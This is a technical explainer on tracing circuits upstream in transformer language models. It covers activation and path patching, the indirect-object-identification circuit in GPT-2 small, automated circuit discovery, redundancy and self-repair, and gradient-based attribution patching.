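# Tracing neural network circuits upstream: methods, coverage and verification

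## Circuits, components and what it means to trace upstream

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network does by working backwards through its computation. A researcher picks an output, such as the next word that a language model predicts, finds the internal parts that produced it, then finds the parts that fed those, and carries on towards the input. The result is a circuit, a subgraph of the network's parts and connections that the researcher claims produces the behaviour. Circuit tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

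The idea comes from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier and identified small algorithms in its weights, including a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this work to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The field's use of "upstream" for earlier layers, towards the input, and "downstream" for later layers, towards the output, also dates from *Zoom In*.

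### A transformer as a running sum

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer has an attention block, made of several attention heads working in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

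r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output of layer i, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output, and r⁽⁰⁾ is the token's starting vector. The running total r is the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Heads and MLPs "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by addition. What one layer writes stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them writes its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the current position into a logit, a raw score, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

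This layout makes tracing feasible. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the starting vector and one for each head and MLP. A normalisation step rescales the total first, so the terms add up exactly only if one holds the scale fixed. But each term is a complicated function of everything that came before it, so explaining a term means going upstream.

Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits cleanly in two. For position i, the head's output is

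h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The attention pattern A says how heavily position i draws on each position j, and it depends on two matrices, the query and key matrices. Researchers call this half the QK circuit: it settles where the head looks. The product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, settles what the head copies from the place it looks at. One can study them separately by running the model once, recording the attention patterns, and holding them frozen in a second run. With the patterns frozen, a head's output is a plain linear function of its input.

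An example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the QK and OV circuits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few late heads, which Wang and colleagues named Name Mover Heads, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Their QK circuits determine where they attend, and their OV circuits copy names. When the researchers passed a name through the OV matrix of one of these heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The same heads would have promoted "John" if they had attended to "John". Explaining why the model outputs "Mary" therefore requires explaining both why the heads attend to that name and why they copy it, and the answers can lie in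 different places upstream.

MLPs work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix to get its output. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

### What to count as a component

A component is any part of the network that the researcher treats as one unit, such as an attention head, a whole MLP layer, a single neuron or something finer. A circuit's nodes are components, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output feeds another, usually through the residual stream. Many researchers count the same head at two token positions as two nodes. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads and, counted this way, includes 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs.

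Heads and MLP layers are large, and each does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Neurons are smaller, but many of them also respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues found one in their image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A path through such a neuron explains little, because the neuron's activity does not show which of these things it was responding to. If two connected neurons respond to five things each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

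The leading explanation is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations, nearly at right angles to the others. Because the angles are not exact, one active concept looks like several others being slightly active. This interference is a small problem if most concepts are absent most of the time. In their simplest experiment, a network had to encode five concepts in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the concepts were always present, but stored more when they were rare, using directions that were not all at right angles.

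Superposition cannot fully explain why neurons have mixed meanings, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a small example. Four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts the next token with certainty there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on in two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with mixed meanings, even though the example involves no superposition.

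Researchers looked for better units than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a learned feature, active on few inputs and meant to represent one concept. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Transcoders extend the idea to circuits by learning to approximate what an MLP layer computes.

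Researchers may have been wrong to abandon neurons as a unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues controlled a model's subject-verb agreement using about a hundred neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons at their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as learned features, and that they mix concepts mostly at weaker activations.

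### Changing the network and measuring the change

A component matters if changing it would change the output. Researchers usually test this by comparing two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs from it only in the information under study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark, while comparing it with the same words in Italian identifies those that track the language. The method cannot detect components that respond only to what the two prompts share. For example, comparing the clean prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the corrupted prompt "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal a component that only registers that the answer is a country.

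Ablation means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative, and there are three common replacements. Zero ablation uses zero, which is often not neutral because later components may depend on the activation's usual average as a constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of texts, which removes only what varies across the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over their original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, typically the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to its ordinary states. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), citing Miller and colleagues, warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic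 Interpretability* that changing only the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

The usual measure of behaviour is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations other than Mary and John. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the logit difference. The measure also suits the running sum, since a component adds a fixed amount to that sum, whereas the same two-point rise in a logit can add 1 or 40 percentage points of probability depending on the starting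 probability.

A known weakness of the logit difference is that damage to the model can look like an improvement. A corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high logit, and a change that only damages the model can lower it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends the logit difference in general, and accepts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's entire output distributions, as a reasonable alternative.

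### The tracing loop

Tracing upstream starts with a target, such as an output. The researcher finds the components that feed into it and keeps the largest contributors, where a component's contribution is its activation times the weight of its connection to the target. Each of those components then becomes a new target, and the process repeats until it meets a stopping rule.

| Component | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
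|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

C is the most active of the three components but contributes least to the output. A contributes most, so A becomes the new target. Two earlier components feed A. D adds 4 and E subtracts 1, which gives A its activation of 3. The trace continues to D, and if D reads directly from the token "Mary", the path is complete and runs from "Mary" through D and A to the output. However, A supplies only half of the output. Keeping B as well would raise the share to five sixths but would require tracing whatever feeds B.

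Every method needs a definition of contribution. The arithmetic in the table credits D with 4, but deleting D gives a different result. A then receives −1 and, if it is a unit that cannot go below zero, falls to 0. The output drops from 6 to 3, so by deletion D is worth 3. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how the output arose and the second describes what would happen without D. The difference can be larger in real networks, because some components take over when others fail. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that start copying names only after the regular Name Mover Heads are ablated. A third option is to use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change, and extrapolate from there.

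The arithmetic version also needs a network in which contributions add up. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gets one by freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation and replacing the MLPs with learned features. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, as in the table.

The other decision is when to stop. Some methods keep a fixed number of top contributors, or every contributor above a threshold. ACDC, an automated search, removes connections one at a time as long as the measured behaviour stays within a set tolerance. Ameisen and colleagues prune by influence on the output, and typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. The size of a published circuit therefore depends on both the model and the stopping rule. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging size and coverage together, so that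 80% of the performance from 1% of the components is a better result than 90% from 10%.

In a real transformer, the loop branches at every attention head, because upstream components determine both where the head attends and what it copies from there. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and found the Name Mover Heads. They judged that the copying needed no further explanation and instead traced what determined where these heads attend, which led them to four earlier heads that reduce attention to "John".

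### One prompt, one task, every input

Circuits differ in how much they are meant to explain. A prompt-level circuit covers a single input. For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and their graph describes only that completion.

A task-level circuit covers a narrower range of inputs than the task's name suggests. The Mary-and-John circuit is based on sentences from 15 templates, and patching results like these are not guaranteed to hold for other prompts. Averaging across prompts can also hide real differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that circuits traced prompt by prompt for this task fall into distinct families.

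A global explanation holds for all inputs because it comes from the weights. In a one-layer example from Elhage and colleagues, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", whatever the text. Such explanations are rare for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues found that the raw weights between learned features are often harder to interpret than the graph for one prompt, because the features interfere with each other.

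Whatever its scope, a circuit faces four questions:

- Is it sufficient: does the behaviour survive when the researcher ablates everything else?
- Is it complete: does it contain every component that contributes?
- Is it minimal: does the behaviour need every part of it?
- Is it what the model actually uses, or one of several circuits that would fit the evidence equally well?

Wang and colleagues applied the first three to their own circuit. It clearly outperformed a naive alternative but failed the hardest test.

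## Tracing upstream by intervention

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John circuit by changing parts of the network and working back from the output. Their task in GPT-2 small is still a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makou and colleagues describe it as three forward passes, a forward pass being one run from input to output:

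1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the other run. Let everything downstream recompute.

Researchers can copy activations in either direction between the clean and corrupted runs. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Researchers usually treat noising as a test of whether the component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

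Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, put both tests on one scale:

score = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ is the logit difference in each run. A score of 1 means that the patched run behaves like the clean one, and 0 means that it behaves like the corrupted one. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If restoring one head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 1, the score is 3/6, so restoring that head recovers half of the behaviour. If corrupting the same head lowers the clean run's logit difference only to 3.4, the score is 5.4/6, so the model loses only a tenth of the behaviour. Both results can be correct, and the gap between them is evidence of how the head combines with others.

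### Path patching

Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the output, through all routes. A head that writes "Mary" at the end of the sentence can score highly, and so can an earlier head that only influences where the later one attends. Tracing upstream requires knowing which components feed into which others, and these scores don't show that.

Path patching therefore corrupts a single connection, from a sender to a receiver. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the score of the connection from component i to component j as

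s_ij = M(clean run) − M(clean run with only i → j corrupted)

where M is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. Isolating one connection takes some care in a transformer, because every later component reads from the same residual stream. Wang and colleagues used four passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the same.
3. Run the clean prompt again, with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head held at its clean output. Let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute. Store the query, key or value that the receiver now computes.
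4. Run the clean prompt once more and insert only that stored value at the receiver. Let everything downstream recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so "direct" here means "not through another head". If the logit difference falls in the fourth pass, the receiver relied on what the sender wrote. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, the researcher treats the final residual stream as the receiver.

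Nguyen and colleagues let the other heads recompute instead of freezing them, so the sender's influence can reach the receiver through intermediate components. They note that a high score in their version does not establish direct communication between two heads.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name is the indirect object of the second clause. A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Tracing upstream, they found heads for these steps in reverse order. For the corrupted prompts, they used the versions with three unrelated names, which have no right answer.

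Wang and colleagues began by patching the path from each head to the logits at the last word, "to". The logit difference dropped sharply when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero), which they called Name Mover Heads. The more one of these heads attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to names, but lower the names' logits. The researchers speculate that this limits the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

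The researchers next looked for what directs the Name Movers' attention. "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably hold little information about the task, so the researchers focused on the queries at the last word. When they patched the path from each earlier head into those queries, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. Corrupting all four paths at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". The researchers named these four the S-Inhibition Heads because they suppress the name of the sentence's subject (S).

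The S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The circuit therefore relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on the name itself.

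The S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to the second "John", so something upstream must already have put the first one's position there. Patching paths into the S-Inhibition Heads' values led to four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend back to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Elhage and colleagues had described this type of head, which continues the pattern A B … A with B. Induction heads depend on Previous Token Heads, which record the preceding token at each position, and another round of path patching found two of those. Patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns.

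| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous Token | 2 | Supply the induction heads |
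| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names when the Name Movers are missing |

With every other head ablated, these 26 heads produced a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap between the two of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. For minimality, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting, though a few barely exceeded that.

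A smaller circuit shows why the first score is not enough. It has 13 heads, none of them backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a better score than the 26-head circuit's. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers removed further heads from both the circuit and the model, and the circuit's performance fell much more.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, but these must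 contribute to the task, because ablating all of them after the first layer drove the logit difference to −1.1.

### Automating the backward sweep

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with ACDC. The algorithm starts from the model's full graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the output of the reduced graph with that of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The edge stays out for good if

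D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Otherwise the edge goes back in. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Leaving out the 432 fixed links inside the heads gives 32,491. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that software libraries differ on such details. Testing an edge takes one forward pass if the program stores the previous score, or two by the count in *Query Circuits* (2025). A full sweep of GPT-2 small therefore needs roughly 33,000 to 66,000 passes, each over the whole set of prompts. *Query Circuits* reports that tracing a single prompt in GPT-2 Large takes about five hours on an A100 GPU, while methods that estimate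 all the effects from gradients take less than ten seconds.

On the IOI task, with 50 prompts from one template and a coarser graph, ACDC finished in eight minutes. It returned nine heads, which were enough to do the task and were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. On a second task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in the hand-found circuit. ACDC can therefore miss most of a hand-found circuit even when it returns no false positives.

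Some of the omissions are systematic. The nine heads did not include the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit difference. Removing them therefore looks like an improvement, and ACDC never recovered them when it used the logit difference as its measure. ACDC found them when it used the KL divergence and a much lower threshold, in a graph of 443 edges that also contained several heads missing from the original circuit.

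The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure and corruption. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the hand-found IOI circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did much worse when it used activations from a corrupted input. The compiled models are a more reliable test because their true circuits are known. The hand-found circuits are incomplete, so a low score against one may partly reflect mistakes in the hand tracing.

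### Causes that one-at-a-time tests miss

Redundancy is a deeper problem for any method that tests one edge at a time. Take a component B with two inputs, A₁ and A₂. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built three versions of B in a one-layer transformer, using the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

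- AND: B = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1), which is on only if both inputs are on.
- OR: B = 1 − ReLU(1 − A₁ − A₂), which is on if at least one input is on.
- ADDER: B = A₁ + A₂, where each input contributes its own share.

An active input equals 1, except that A₂ equals 1.5 in the ADDER. The table gives the value of B in each run.

| Gate | Clean run | Corrupt A₁ | Corrupt A₂ | Corrupted run | Restore A₁ | Restore A₂ |
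|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Corrupting either input of the AND gate switches B off, so noising detects both causes. With the OR gate, the other input keeps B on, so noising one input at a time makes both causes look irrelevant, even though corrupting both together would switch B off.

Denoising gives the reverse result. Restoring one input of the OR gate is enough to switch B on, so denoising identifies both causes. Restoring one input of the AND gate has no effect while the other is still off, so both causes look irrelevant. The ADDER responds in every case.

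ACDC does slightly better than the table suggests, because it keeps its earlier removals in place. At an OR gate, removing the first input has no effect, so ACDC removes it. Removing the second input then does have an effect, because it is the only one left, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a toy transformer that ACDC finds exactly one of the two inputs, and that the search order determines which one. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but includes only one of its two causes. This is one reason repeated searches can return different circuits that work about equally well, as Makou and colleagues observed.

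### Combining noising and denoising

Since each test misses some edges that the other detects, Chen and colleagues ran both and sorted the edges by which test found them. Edges found only by noising indicate an AND gate, those found only by denoising indicate an OR gate, and those found by both indicate an ADDER. To build a single circuit, they added up the damage from the two tests. Their version of ACDC leaves out an edge only if the combined change in KL divergence, over the clean and corrupted runs, is below the threshold.

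They tried this in GPT-2 small on IOI, the later-year task and a grammatical agreement task. They used three search methods (ACDC, a gradient method, and EdgePruning, which uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep) and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the noising circuit had left backup routes in the model. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits found with ACDC, two noising circuits differed on average in about 22 more edges than two combined circuits did. With EdgePruning, they differed in about 90 more.

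When run on their own, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour, except with the gradient method. The theory predicts this, since one working input is enough to keep an OR gate on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage of their circuits, a fuller list of causes, hard to demonstrate.

The sorted edges of the IOI circuit form a plausible pattern. AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, the Name Movers need input from both the S-Inhibition Heads and the induction heads. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. ADDER gates contribute the most to the output.

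However, these labels are reliable only if the noising and denoising circuits are equally fine-grained. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges end up in the AND group. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits the same number of edges, which is an assumption about the model rather than a measurement of it. The proportions of the gates also change with the search method, so they cannot yet be treated as properties of the model. ACDC finds the three types in nearly equal numbers, while EdgePruning finds mostly ADDER edges.

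Both tests also miss some arrangements. Suppose B is on whenever at least two of its three inputs are on. Corrupting one input leaves two on, so B doesn't change, and restoring only one input is not enough to switch B on. Nguyen and colleagues may have found something similar when they studied step-by-step deduction in five models, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B. The heads that choose the next rule or premise were easy to locate. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring 30 of the 1,024 heads recovered nearly all of the clean behaviour for either choice. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt mostly scored much lower on both tests. Restoring the best of them recovered little, and corrupting them did limited harm. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads carry overlapping copies of the same information.

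### Backup heads and self-repair

An OR gate's two inputs are active at the same time, whereas a backup head takes over only after another head fails. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads by ablating all three Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the ablation to ruin the behaviour. Other heads had begun to write the right name, and the Negative Name Movers had become less negative. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest replacements Backup Name Mover Heads. Only four of these normally behave like Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and two favour "John".

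Path patching made the Name Movers easy to find because it holds every other head at its clean output, so the backup heads cannot respond. If the researchers had started by ablating heads and looking for a drop in performance, they might have dismissed the three heads that contribute most to the answer.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, so the model can also compensate by lowering that score less.

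Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They first computed a head's direct effect, the amount that it adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far that logit actually moved:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

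If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has compensated for 60% of the lost contribution.

Across a million tokens of text, many heads in the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did later layers of other models. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it. On some tokens the logit hardly recovered, and on others it ended up higher than before the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the damage from ablation at all.

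Part of the repair involves no backup component. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and cancel less when those components write less.

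A near-zero ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. The component may instead be one input of an OR gate, have a backup that takes over, or have a small score because of the normalisation. Freezing the later heads and measuring the component's direct effect will reveal a contribution hidden by self-repair, provided the component writes directly to the output. Restoring the component in a corrupted run can reveal an OR gate. The most thorough check is to ablate components in groups, so that their backups are removed too, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone form about 67 million groups. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample, and their worst failures came from mixed groups of heads with no obvious reason to be removed together.

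## Estimating the effects with gradients

Direct patching needs at least one forward pass for each component or edge it tests. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with one gradient-based calculation.

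### A straight-line estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a + δ its activation on the corrupted one. M is the measure of behaviour, treated as a function of that one activation while everything downstream recomputes. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Taylor's theorem writes M(a + δ) as M(a), plus a first-order term, plus terms of second order and higher. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

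Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient ∇M(a) for every activation in the network in one backward pass. Estimating every component's effect therefore takes two forward passes, to collect the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For a sender u and a receiver v,

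score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. That input is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so one gradient per receiver serves all its incoming edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. In GPT-2 small this replaces about 32,000 forward passes per pair of prompts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored every edge over 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

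EAP cannot use the KL divergence from the unpatched model as its measure. That divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so every gradient is zero. If EAP uses the logit difference instead, ranking by absolute score at least keeps components like the Negative Name Movers, which ACDC lost when it used the same measure.

### Where the straight line misses

Suppose M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 1. The true effect is 2² − 1² = 3. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The estimate is too low by the second-order term, which is half the second derivative times the square of the change, or ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. A quadratic has no higher-order terms, so adding this one makes the estimate exact.

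Saturation causes a worse error. Suppose M(a) equals a for values from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. The second derivative there is also zero, so a second-order correction would not help.

Errors of this kind are common in real networks. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at distinguishing the edges in circuits that researchers had found by hand from other edges. A method can evidently sort edges fairly well even when it gets the size of their effects wrong.

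Integrated gradients, an older technique for judging which inputs matter, handles saturation by averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over a third of the path and 0 elsewhere, so the average is ⅓. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −1, the true effect. But the average has to be estimated from a limited number of points, which can introduce error. With five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3), only the first falls where the gradient is 1, so the average is ⅕ and the estimated effect is −0.6.

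Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this technique with EAP to make EAP-IG:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(xₖ)

Here xₖ is a blend of the two prompts' token vectors, k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, so in theory EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP. Zhang and Wang found that it took about three times as long, or 4.9 seconds for GPT-2 small. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, although circuits built from direct patching sometimes did better than both. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero at the blended inputs.

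Blending the prompts changes every component at once, so an EAP-IG score includes interactions between components, and adding steps does not turn it into the effect of patching one edge alone. Getting that effect requires moving a single component along its path while the others stay clean. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 steps each, takes about 25 GPU-days per task. However, this figure is weak evidence about the value of approximations, because it comes from 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas patching the same heads directly takes 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact answer.

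Taking a single gradient halfway along the path requires less compute. In the a² example, the gradient at 1.5 is 3, which gives the true effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients came close to the measured effect of swapping a whole activation at a language model's readout.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang set out to predict when the first-order estimate will fail. They write its error as

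Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. It describes how the gradient itself changes, and it depends on everything between the component and the output. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared this network-level curvature with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Across three models the network-level figure was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinearities further downstream, which repairs at the patched component cannot reach.

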